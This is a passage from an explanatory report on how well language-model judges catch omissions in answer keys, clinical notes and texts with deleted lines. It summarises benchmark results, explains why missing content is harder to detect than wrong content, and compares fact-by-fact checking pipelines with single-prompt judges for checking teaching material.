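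The 72B model found more of the missing words than the 14B model (37.5%), but largely by suggesting far more words. It proposed more than five additions to each sound key, enough to double the length of a typical one. Each incomplete key lacked two words, so the model found an average of 0.75 per key. If it added as many words to incomplete keys as to sound ones, only about one addition in seven was correct, compared with one in four for the 14B model. A teacher who accepted all its suggestions would mark wrong answers as right.

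Chen and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet leaves out some synonyms, so some of the additions counted as errors may be good answers. This makes the 72B model's additions look worse than they were, but it doesn't explain the low detection rates, because WordNet lists all the deleted words.

A less obvious problem is that the 14B model proposed deleting nearly two correct words from each sound key. In an incomplete key, its review would restore about 0.3 of the two missing words on average. A teacher who followed its advice on a sound key would therefore create more omissions than it would repair in an incomplete one.

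### Subtracting the unnecessary edits

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from late 2025. Besides the WordNet keys, they gave it 114 word lists with indisputable answers. For each, the model saw 15 words, a rule such as "ends in s" or "has at least eight letters", and a proposed list of the words that fit. To find an omission, it only had to check each of the 15 words against the rule.

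GPT-5.1 found 63.6% of the missing words and 94.3% of the wrong ones. These figures look respectable, but it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the sound lists and removals from 64.0% of them. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

missing words: 63.6% − 54.4% = 9.2 percentage points

wrong words: 94.3% − 64.0% = 30.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for missing words, −1.3 to 19.7 points, includes zero, so the corrected result could be due to chance. The interval for wrong words, 21.5 to 39.5 points, is clearly above zero. An earlier run of the same test gave about 4 points for missing words and 28 for wrong ones.

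For omissions in the WordNet keys, the same subtraction gives −27.3 points, because GPT-5.1 found 56.9% of the missing synonyms but proposed additions to 84.2% of the sound keys. This negative result understates the model's ability to find missing words, since GPT-5.1 named more than half of them.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because the detection rate includes only additions of the correct word, while the false-alarm rate includes any addition. Suppose five of the 15 words satisfy a rule and the researchers remove two of them from the list. Twelve words are then off the list, including the two that belong on it. A reviewer that added one of those 12 at random in 54.4% of cases would find a missing word in only about 9% of the lists, or about 25% if it added three. GPT-5.1 was therefore much better than guessing at identifying which words were missing.

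GPT-5.1 was weak at telling incomplete lists from complete ones. Suppose an editor gives it 100 lists, 10 of them incomplete. At these rates, it would propose additions to about 49 of the 90 complete lists and at least six of the 10 incomplete ones. The editor would have to check 55 or more lists to find those six, and the other incomplete lists might not be among them. The raw detection rate ignores these false alarms, but subtracting the false-alarm rate makes GPT-5.1 look less capable than it was. The subtraction also understates its performance on wrong words, for the same reason, though its detection rate there was still clearly higher than its false-alarm rate.

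Reasoning before answering might change these results. In a related test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list all the words that satisfied a rule, and its F1 was 0.673 without reasoning and 0.976 with it. The benefit was less consistent when models had to write tests for computer programs, a task with no simple rule. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.650 to 0.864 but didn't improve GPT-5.1's. Synonyms and most explanations have no simple rule either, so reasoning may not consistently help models check them.

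### Clinical notes with a missing fact

Most teaching material is continuous prose, unlike answer keys, which are lists. Fox and colleagues tested model judges on prose notes of medical consultations. The judge received each note with the transcript of the consultation, much as a teacher might give a model a lesson along with the textbook chapter it is based on.

It was surprisingly hard to produce notes that certainly lacked a particular fact. The clinician-written notes in public collections already had gaps of their own, so Fox and colleagues first had to make complete ones. They worked in four steps:

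1. Models extracted the facts from each transcript, and other models audited the results. On consultations for which people had already written down the facts, the extraction recovered 646 of 650.
2. The researchers used this list of facts to repair the note.
3. They located every place where the repaired note stated each fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once.
4. They deleted a fact, and a panel of models from different families checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

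The panel rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, usually because some trace of it remained or the note now read unnaturally. Fox and colleagues discarded the rejected notes. Models did most of the checking, but a physician on the research team reviewed 70 items from various stages of the study.

The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 sound ones. The omitted fact was completely missing from 150 of the 293 notes, partly present in 86, and still stated elsewhere in 57. The last case is like a lesson that leaves "greater than 1" out of its definition of prime numbers but includes it in the closing summary.

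A GPT-family model judged the notes without reasoning and with a limit on answer length. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match what companies typically spend on automatic checks. They varied three things: whether the model checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or combined eight answers.

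The pair columns show paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a single note.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered content | Pairs: omissions | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged sound notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
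| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

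The upper four rows are weak evidence that models can't find omissions, because nobody asked those judges to look for any. They show that a check for unsupported statements will not also catch missing ones. The lower four rows are stronger evidence, because those judges had the transcript and instructions to look for missing information, and still scored only 0.539 to 0.634 on omissions.

The best of them did somewhat better when the missing fact was clinically critical (0.683) than when it was peripheral (0.568). It scored 0.690 when the fact was missing from the whole note, but only 0.526 when the note stated it elsewhere. Accepting some of those notes may be reasonable, since the information is still there, but a doctor or student who reads only the section with the omission would miss it.

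Single notes are harder to judge than pairs. Suppose 300 notes in a batch of 1,000 lack a fact. The best judge would flag about 25 of those 300 and 46 of the 700 complete notes, so 35% of its flags would be right. Flagging notes at random would be almost as accurate, with 30% of flags right. Lowering the threshold for a flag wouldn't solve this, because the judge gave similar scores to complete and incomplete notes.

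The same judge was much better at finding false statements than at noticing missing facts. Fox and colleagues also tested it on 300 medical texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians had labelled the errors. It caught 51.3% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, even though, unlike in the test for missing facts, it had no source document for comparison. The texts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

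The researchers had also created the notes with added or altered content before most of the notes with omissions, and any difference in how they made the two sets could have affected the results. When they excluded the older omissions, the gap between the two kinds of error widened slightly.

### A different model and different judges

The results for single notes depend on the model. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini-family judge, using the same prompts. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the difference between the two kinds of error remained.

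On single notes, however, the better of the two Gemini judges flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of notes with an omission and only 0.9% to 3.6% of sound ones. In the same imaginary batch of 1,000 notes, it would flag about 60 of the 300 incomplete notes and between 6 and 25 of the 700 sound ones. Most of its flags would be correct, but it would miss four in five omissions. Gemini's reasoning couldn't be switched off, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the model family or from the reasoning.

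Most other types of judge were also worse at catching omissions than added or altered content. One that rated the note on several named qualities scored 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on added or altered content. Another, prompted specifically to find omissions and given eight worked examples, scored 0.639 and 0.754. The exception was a judge that listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It did better on omissions than on other errors.

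Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells evaluation of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that simple judges fail and that a more elaborate check works. But they also tested the judge Composo was using in production, and it did badly, scoring 0.518 on omissions and 0.886 on added or altered content. They have released the notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

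### Summaries with one fact removed

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made a second version of each of 80 summaries with one fact missing. The missing facts included quantities, reasons for decisions and 24 qualifications. The missing qualifications are perhaps the closest thing in these experiments to a missing condition in a definition.

They compared eight existing kinds of checker by AUROC, the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen incomplete summary a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the eight checkers scored between 0.501 and 0.640. One checker, which prompted Qwen2.5 14B eight times to say whether the summary omitted something from the source, scored 0.552.

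Knowing what to look for didn't necessarily help much. Another checker was given the missing fact and combined Qwen2.5 14B's verdict on whether the summary covered it with the output of a smaller specialised model, but it scored only 0.622. These models are small and fairly old, and several of the checkers were simplified versions of published methods, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. They do show that even a check for one named fact can fail if the model doing it is weak.

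### Missing lines with both texts side by side

A much simpler task is to compare a complete text with a copy that has lines missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on this, some both with and without reasoning. For poems, the prompt described a student practising a recitation. The model received the original poem and the student's version, and had to list exactly the lines the student had missed.

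Other items used sequences of numbers, or code changes from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. About 10% of the lines were missing. A simple computer program could solve every item perfectly, but many of the models did badly. These are some of their F1 scores, as percentages:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
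| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

To test whether omissions made the task hard, Fu and colleagues gave three models texts with extra lines instead of missing ones. The models' F1 scores for finding the extra lines were around 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code. However, the extra lines came from Harry Potter books, so they stood out in the poems and even more in the code. Extra lines by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison. The experiment supports the claim that omissions are harder to find, but it probably exaggerates the difference.

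The models also tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing, especially with poems and numbers. That is discouraging for anyone checking lessons, because a lesson is more likely to be missing one condition than a tenth of its text.

Newer results are scarce. As of June 2026, the leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original models. But in *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) ran the test with Claude Sonnet 4 as part of a project on reproducing research. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, far above most of the earlier models. Their first full run had gone much worse, so they repeated it in smaller batches with automatic checks and reran the batches that failed. The scores therefore better reflect what the model can do with careful supervision than what it would do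 in a single attempt.

Code changes remained difficult. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.7% with the original prompt and 23.4% with a more general one. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed an average of 13 lines when fewer than four were missing. With the general prompt, it listed an average of 26. As with the 72B model and the answer keys, a high detection rate came with many false alarms.

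Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of how well a model checks teaching material. Fu and colleagues note that their test covers only deleted text, not missing steps in an argument, and that solving it would not prove that a model can handle omissions in general. The poem scores are relevant to a teacher checking whether a copied or shortened text has lost a passage, but a newly written explanation has no original to compare it with line by line.

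### From keys and notes to definitions and explanations

None of these experiments planted omissions in explanations or lessons written for students. The closest evidence on definitions comes from a study by Ejaz and colleagues, which used definitions of technical terms for professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about half of the phrases deleted from them.

The answer-key results probably apply most directly to lists, such as acceptable quiz answers, the senses of a word or the exceptions to a grammar rule. But the item missing from a key was always a whole word, whereas the faulty definition of a prime number lacks a condition and is still grammatical and sounds complete.

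Clinical notes are more like a summary of a chapter or a lecture, because a source determines what they should contain. But the facts in a consultation are specific to one patient, so a model can learn about a penicillin allergy only from the transcript, whereas it should already know the definition of a prime number. A model that checks a lesson against a textbook may therefore be able to notice a gap from either its general knowledge or the source. Models had only their own knowledge to check the WordNet keys and only the transcript to check the patient facts in the clinical notes. A model that can use both might do better than in either experiment, particularly if it is a recent one that reasons before answering.

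Teaching material could also be harder to check, because much more could be added to it. Chen and colleagues could count every unnecessary addition as an error, since each key had a fixed set of answers. A lesson on prime numbers could reasonably include many other facts, and a model might suggest several of them along with the missing condition "greater than 1". The model would have found the omission by the standard of the answer-key experiment, but the teacher would still have to recognise which suggestion corrects a mistake.

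## Why missing content is harder to find than wrong content

Models miss planted omissions far more often than planted wrong statements, and researchers have offered several explanations. Some apply to any reviewer, human or machine, and others only to language models. The difference matters because better models might overcome the weaknesses of current ones, but not a logical limit.

### A missing entry has to be thought of first

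Chen and colleagues begin with a logical argument about a hypothetical reviewer checking a list of answers. The reviewer can ask whether any word they can name belongs on the list, and always gets the right reply. But they have fewer questions than there are words outside the list, and no outside guarantee that the list is complete, such as knowing how many right answers exist.

This reviewer can find every wrong entry by asking one question about each word on the list, but can never establish that nothing is missing. The reviewer always leaves at least one word outside the list unchecked, and the answers to the other questions would be the same whether or not that word belonged on the list.

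In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name words that can mean "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies". The only right answers, taken from WordNet, are *archetype*, *original* and *pilot*. Suppose a reviewer checks the list "archetype, copy, original" by asking whether each word is right. The replies are yes, no and yes, so the reviewer strikes out *copy*. The replies would be the same if *pilot* were not a right answer, so they give no hint that it is missing. Only a question about *pilot* would help, and thinking of that question is the hard part. When Qwen2.5 14B wrote its own list, it left out *pilot* and included at least seven words that WordNet doesn't give, although one of them, *template*, seems a reasonable answer.

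This result shows only that such a reviewer can't certify that a list is complete. They may still notice an omission, since anyone might happen to think of *pilot*. Someone who knows that there should be three answers can also see that a list of two is too short, though not which word to add. The limit doesn't apply to a reviewer who has enough questions to ask about every possible word.

The argument applies equally to language models and to a teacher checking a glossary. It probably explains much of the difficulty with synonyms, because the reviewer has to search a whole language for them. But it can't explain why GPT-5.1 struggled with the lists based on spelling rules, because the model was given all 15 candidates. It also can't explain the difficulty with missing lines of poetry, because the prompt included the complete poem. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed errors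 and omissions about equally often, which is weak evidence that models have some further difficulty with omissions.

Omissions are also harder to confirm. Fox and colleagues audited notes from three commercial products and had a panel check the suspected faults. The panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing one line with the transcript, but has to read the whole note to confirm that a fact is missing. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that about a quarter were rejected because the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. The rate may also be low because many of the omissions suspected in the first search were weakly supported.

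### Reviews that only delete

The logical argument has a practical consequence for any review that only removes mistakes. For a list, precision is the share of entries that are right, and recall is the share of right answers included. If a reviewer deletes only wrong entries, then:

precision after review ≥ precision before review

recall after review = recall before review

Two of the four entries in the list "archetype, copy, original, specimen" are right, so its precision is 50%. It contains two of the three right answers, so its recall is 67%. Deleting *copy* raises precision to 67%, and also deleting *specimen* raises it to 100%. Recall stays at 67% because deleting entries cannot add the missing answer.

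Real reviewers may also delete right answers, as the models in the answer-key experiment proposed to do, so a list of answers can become less complete with every round of review. The same could happen to a lesson if the check covers only whether each statement is correct. A writer can pass such a check by cutting every sentence the judge flags, which may remove a true but awkwardly worded exception along with the errors.

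### Nothing for attention to find

Fu and colleagues suggest that missing content is harder for language models to find because of how they process text. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). A mechanism called attention determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. It compares the information relevant at a given point with a set of numbers, called a key, for each available token. Attention can match the tokens of a wrong sentence because they have keys, but a deleted sentence leaves no tokens and therefore no keys to match.

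To test the idea, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a marker wherever they had removed a line. The marker was either a row of underscores or the words "missing line". The table shows the average F1 score, as a percentage, across poems, numbers and code changes.

| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
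| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

Both markers helped all three models on every type of text. The attention explanation predicts this, but so do other explanations. A marker gives the model a token to attend to, but it also shows the model where to look, which would help a person comparing two long poems too. The explanation also can't account for all of the difficulty, because GPT-4.1 mini scored only 52.1% even with every gap marked. Fu and colleagues call it an initial hypothesis. They ran no significance tests and didn't examine attention inside the models.

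*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) shows that attention can register an absence, through "absence rules" in the first attention layer. In one example, a certain token normally activates a feature of the network, but the word "twitter" draws attention away from that token and suppresses the feature. When the feature is active, it therefore indicates that "twitter" is absent. Such patterns may be fairly rare in ordinary text, and each depends on a specific word that the network has learned to respond to. Noticing that a definition lacks some unspecified condition is much harder. Still, the finding rules out the strongest version of the attention argument, that transformers cannot represent absence at all.

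Fox and colleagues tested both the logical and the attention explanations by giving a judge a list of the facts in the transcript. The judge then didn't have to think of what might be missing, and it had text to attend to for each fact. The list should have helped a lot if either explanation were complete, but the judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.570 to 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. The judge also gave all 198 notes one of only four scores, which left little room for a single missing fact to change the result. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped much more, so part of the problem seems to be the single overall score.

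### Judging, listing and writing the rule

Another explanation is that models are better at recognising right answers than at producing all of them. Chen and colleagues tested this with their lists of 15 words and rules such as "ends in s". They asked Qwen2.5 models to list the words that fit a rule, to judge each word separately, and to write the rule as a short Python program, which a computer ran on the words. The table shows the F1 scores.

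| Model | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | not tested |

The smallest model listed the words very poorly but wrote nearly perfect programs, so it had not misunderstood the rules. However, the prompt stated each rule, and the model only had to translate it into code for the computer to apply. The programs therefore don't show that the model could tell which words fit, and its judging score suggests that it often couldn't. One likely reason is that language models process pieces of words, which makes questions about individual letters harder.

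A version with numbers avoids that problem. The models judged almost perfectly whether a given number was, for example, even or prime (0.94 to 1.00), but their lists of such numbers scored only 0.66 to 0.79. This is better evidence that a model can recognise each right answer and still fail to list them all.

Chen and colleagues also tried an intermediate task, in which the model wrote yes or no for each of the 15 words in a single reply. The 72B model scored 0.714 on this task, compared with 0.483 when it listed only the words that fit. Asking about each word in a separate prompt, scored the same way, raised this only to 0.718. The 72B model did better because it had to write something about every word, whereas it could skip words when it listed only those that fit. The 7B model gained less from the intermediate task (0.405 to 0.471) and reached 0.646 only with separate prompts.

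Models may overlook omissions because the question "Is anything missing?" lets them skip a candidate without mentioning it, much as the listing task does. Models can produce some of the words they skip. A single list by the 72B model contained 54% of the right words on average, while 16 attempts combined contained 84%.

Wrong additions, as well as omissions, lower the listing scores. In one test, 42% of the words that the 3B model listed weren't among the 15 it had received. In another, the 7B model listed an average of 6.8 words when only 4.9 fit the rule. This over-listing also counts against the idea that models leave things out because their later training rewards short answers. A version of the 7B model without that training listed even more words, 8.5 on average, and its F1 was almost the same (0.384 against 0.382).

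### Whether reasoning removes the weakness

The models in those tests answered immediately. Many newer models can reason first, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Chen and colleagues found that this greatly improved GPT-5.1's word lists but helped less consistently with writing tests for computer programs. The table shows how far each model's F1 for producing the list or the tests fell below its F1 for judging individual words or programs, with and without a low level of reasoning.

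| Task | Model | Shortfall without reasoning | Shortfall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing words | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Listing words | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Writing program tests | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Writing program tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

When the model had an explicit rule, even a little reasoning nearly removed the weakness, probably because the model could apply the rule word by word before answering. GPT-5.1's remaining shortfall could easily be due to chance. The program tests had no such rule, and the models had to work out from a written description what a correct program should do. GPT-5.1's apparent decline on these tests may also be due to chance.

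The program tests are an imperfect guide to omissions, because models often failed by demanding too much. For example, Qwen2.5 14B had to test a program that separates groups of brackets. The description didn't mention badly formed input, but the model's tests required an error message for it, so they rejected a correct solution. A marking scheme has the same fault if it takes off points for something the question didn't ask for. Synonyms would have been a better test of reasoning without an explicit rule, but Chen and colleagues didn't try reasoning on them.

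Reasoning helped only moderately on the clinical notes, which are closer to teaching material. Fox and colleagues found that a high level of reasoning raised a simple judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A judge with a more elaborate prompt, written to find omissions, gained almost nothing (0.635 to 0.649). Reasoning helped judges more with added or altered content than with omissions, though only 20 pairs of notes tested additions or alterations. When a deleted fact was still stated elsewhere in the note, the judges stayed at about chance.

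Reasoning brought only modest gains in finding missing lines. Fu and colleagues report that it raised average F1 by 7.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often wrote several times as much text as the original document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that they were reconstructing the document to find what was missing. This method works only when there is an original to reconstruct.

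### Which case a definition resembles

A mathematical definition is fairly similar to the word lists, because it gives a rule that a model can apply. A reasoning model could test the definition of a prime number as "a number divisible only by 1 and itself" on 1, 2, 3 and 4, and find that it wrongly includes 1. But because the rule itself is faulty, the model has to know independently that 1 isn't prime. It also has to think of trying 1, so a case that a definition wrongly includes can be as hard to spot as a word missing from a list.

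A reviewer checking a definition of primes would obviously try small numbers, but the case that exposes a missing condition is often less obvious. For example, "A widow is a woman whose husband has died" fits every widow a reviewer is likely to think of. To notice that it lacks "and who has not remarried", the reviewer has to think of a woman who married again after her husband died.

A dictionary entry with several senses is more like the synonyms, since no rule generates the meanings of "bat". Most explanations have no such rule either. Reasoning may help somewhat if there is a textbook chapter to compare an explanation with, as it did with the clinical notes. Without a source, the reviewer has to think of every exception and step that a student might need, and the logical limit applies in full. A model could reason at length about an explanation of multiplying fractions, confirm that each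 step is correct, and still miss that a student may not know what to do with a mixed number such as 2½.

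## Methods for making model checks notice omissions

Telling a model to look harder may not help much if the difficulty lies in thinking of what might be missing. Fox and colleagues varied five things about judges that gave one overall verdict on a clinical note: what the judge checked, how it answered, how many times they asked it, how they worded the prompt, and whether a program rewrote the prompt. None of these changes gave usable detection with false alarms at 10% or below.

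### Changing the question

Most of the changes made the judge stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Asking for a score out of ten lowered both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and combining eight answers made little difference. Telling a yes/no judge to check completeness as well as accuracy raised its detection rate to 40.3% and its false-alarm rate to 31.8%.

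A second test shows that the extra strictness was indiscriminate. Fox and colleagues added "and complete" and a clause about omissions to a prompt for judging the MEDEC texts, whose errors are wrong statements, not omissions. The share of faulty texts the judge flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of sound texts it flagged rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the thresholds were set to give 10% false alarms, the judge detected the same share of errors with either prompt.

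The prompt for Composo's production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line slightly lowered the share of omissions the judge detected, from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions. This result supports asking for omissions explicitly in checking prompts, although the judge still missed about three in four with that instruction.

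Fox and colleagues used a method called GEPA to rewrite the judge's prompt automatically. GEPA runs the judge on examples, gives a second model descriptions of the judge's mistakes, and keeps the second model's rewritten prompt if it scores better. In the main experiment, GEPA used 45 consultations for rewriting the prompt and 20 more for choosing the best version, and the researchers kept 47 for a final test.

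One prompt, for a judge that checked facts one at a time, grew from 564 to 3,183 characters, with sensible additions such as a warning that a surviving fragment of a fact may not be enough. Paired discrimination rose by 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to choose the prompt, but fell by 2.3 points on the final 47. With a prompt for judging the whole note, it rose by 7.3 points on the first set but only 0.4 on the final one. A publisher who tunes a prompt on a few dozen lessons could easily be misled in the same way.

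### Asking the same model again

Chen and colleagues expected that a model could repair its own lists, because it was better at judging single words than at listing them. They tested self-validation in the strict sense by having each model write a list ten times, combining the results, and asking the same model whether each word belonged.

| Model | Right words in one list | Right words in ten lists combined | F1 of one list | F1 after combining and filtering |
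|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28% | 43% | 0.169 | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 55% | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% | 52% | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42% | 49% | 0.168 | 0.143 |

Only the 14B model improved, and by too little to rule out chance. Even ten lists combined lacked about half of the right words, so the filter could not approve them. It also rejected right words that were in the lists. For the 3B model, the share of right words fell from 43% to 19% after filtering.

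The paper labels this as a test on the lists with spelling rules, but the scores for single lists match those for synonyms. If the test did use synonyms, the F1 scores are probably too low, because WordNet leaves out some valid synonyms. Those omissions would not affect the shares of right words found.

Outside information worked much better. Chen and colleagues also had models write tests for computer programs, and most sets of tests rejected many correct programs. The researchers ran each set on one program they knew was correct and discarded the sets that rejected it. Across seven models, this reduced the share of other correct programs that the tests rejected from 58–95% to about 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the sets remained.

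Replacing each wrong expected result with the one the correct program returned made many of the other test sets usable. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the share of usable sets from 21% to 69%, and these sets still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The repaired tests were somewhat less reliable on programs written by other model families, wrongly rejecting 7.5% of correct ones, compared with 3.6%.

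A teacher could test an answer key by using it to grade answers already known to be correct, including unusual ones. If one of them doesn't match the key, the key has a gap. But this test finds only gaps that affect the known answers, and someone has to collect those answers first.

### Enumerate-then-check

Fox and colleagues got usable detection by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

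1. **Extract.** A model lists the facts that the source establishes. It doesn't see the text under review, so gaps in that text can't affect the list. A consultation yielded about 39 facts.
2. **Audit and grade.** Another model removes unsupported and duplicate entries, then uses a written rubric to grade each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remained.
3. **Check.** A judge gives a separate verdict on whether the text contains each fact. The pipeline then looks again for any fact the judge marked absent.
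4. **Decide.** The pipeline flags the text if any critical fact is absent.

The researchers ran this only on clinical notes, but the prime-number definition shows how it could work for teaching material. Suppose a textbook defines a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and adds that 2 is the only even prime. The text under review says, "A prime number is a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself."

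| Item from the textbook | Grade | Is it in the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A prime is a whole number | Critical | Yes |
| A prime is greater than 1 | Critical | No |
| Only 1 and itself divide it | Critical | Yes |
| 2 is the only even prime | Supporting | No |

The pipeline would flag the definition and report that "greater than 1" is missing. The judge doesn't need to come up with 1 as a counterexample, because the list already contains the condition. The fact about 2 is also missing, but it doesn't trigger a flag because it is only a supporting fact.

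The grades prevent many false alarms. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but so did the false-alarm rate, to 35.7%. A simpler method with no audit or grades checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because hardly any note contained all of those facts.

Giving a separate verdict on each fact matters even more than having the list. A judge that had the list but gave one overall score reached a paired discrimination of only 0.634 on omissions. A two-step version of the pipeline, which used a similar list and judged each fact separately, reached 0.786.

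Averaging those verdicts would lose much of the benefit. Sound notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

### One prompt that does the whole job

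The second successful method came from an earlier run of GEPA, which had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. The prompt had seemed to fail because every judge in the search had to answer without reasoning first, so it couldn't list the facts. On the 47 final-test consultations, the prompt caught 10.3% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms.

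With a high level of reasoning, the judge caught 32.1% using the same prompt, with 2.1% false alarms. It gave nearly every sound note 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. The table shows the results of both methods on the full set of notes.

| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms | Critical omissions detected | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
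| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its grade |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

The single prompt found more omissions for about a tenth of the price. Its detection rate counts a note as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it, but the price seems to be for one run. Single runs detected 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%. Ordinary judges that answered once, without reasoning, cost 0.4 to 0.8 cents.

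The pipeline's flags are more useful than a score. A person can act on "Check whether the definition says that primes are greater than 1" in a few seconds, but has to reread the whole text if given a score of 9. The pipeline also needs a separate check for wrong statements. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.661, lower than any of the eight simple judges, because a false statement doesn't make any of the listed facts disappear from the text. The single prompt scored 0.978 on such content.

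The pipeline may do well only on the kinds of omissions its builders had in mind, because it starts with a list of facts from the transcript, as the researchers did when they built the notes. Fox and colleagues counter that the simpler method with 62 facts had similar paired discrimination, even though it used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but was one of the researchers.

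The researchers also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. This probably matters little for the pipeline, because it did slightly better (27.8%) on the omissions that weren't used to choose its rule.

It is less clear that listing the facts explains the single prompt's success. With the same amount of reasoning, a plain prompt that asked only for a score on accuracy and completeness had almost the same paired discrimination on omissions (0.670 against 0.669). The flagging rule relied on sound notes getting full marks, and nobody tested whether the plain prompt would also give them full marks. The pipeline's lead also shrank with a Gemini judge. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions and a plain Gemini judge detected 16.5%. A publisher with a strong reasoning model should therefore try a plain request first and measure how much the list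 adds.

### What a thousand checks would produce

Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 definitions, and 300 of them have an omission. The 300 is illustrative because nobody knows the true share, and the rates come from clinical notes. The last row is for the yes/no judge that checked both accuracy and completeness.

| Method | Omissions found | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Omissions missed |
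|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 74 | 19 | 80% | 226 |
| Single prompt | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 |
| Ordinary yes/no judge | 121 | 223 | 35% | 179 |

The yes/no judge finds ten more omissions than the single prompt, but reviewers would have to read 344 flagged definitions instead of 154. For many publishers, finding ten more omissions would not justify the extra reading.

None of the three methods can certify that a definition is complete. The single prompt would pass 846 definitions, and 189 of them (22%) would still have an omission. Before the check, 30% of definitions had an omission, so a pass is only weak evidence that a definition is complete.

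If only 50 of the 1,000 definitions had an omission, the single prompt would find 18 of them and raise 59 false alarms, while the yes/no judge would find 20 and raise 302 false alarms.

### Facts stated elsewhere, and real notes

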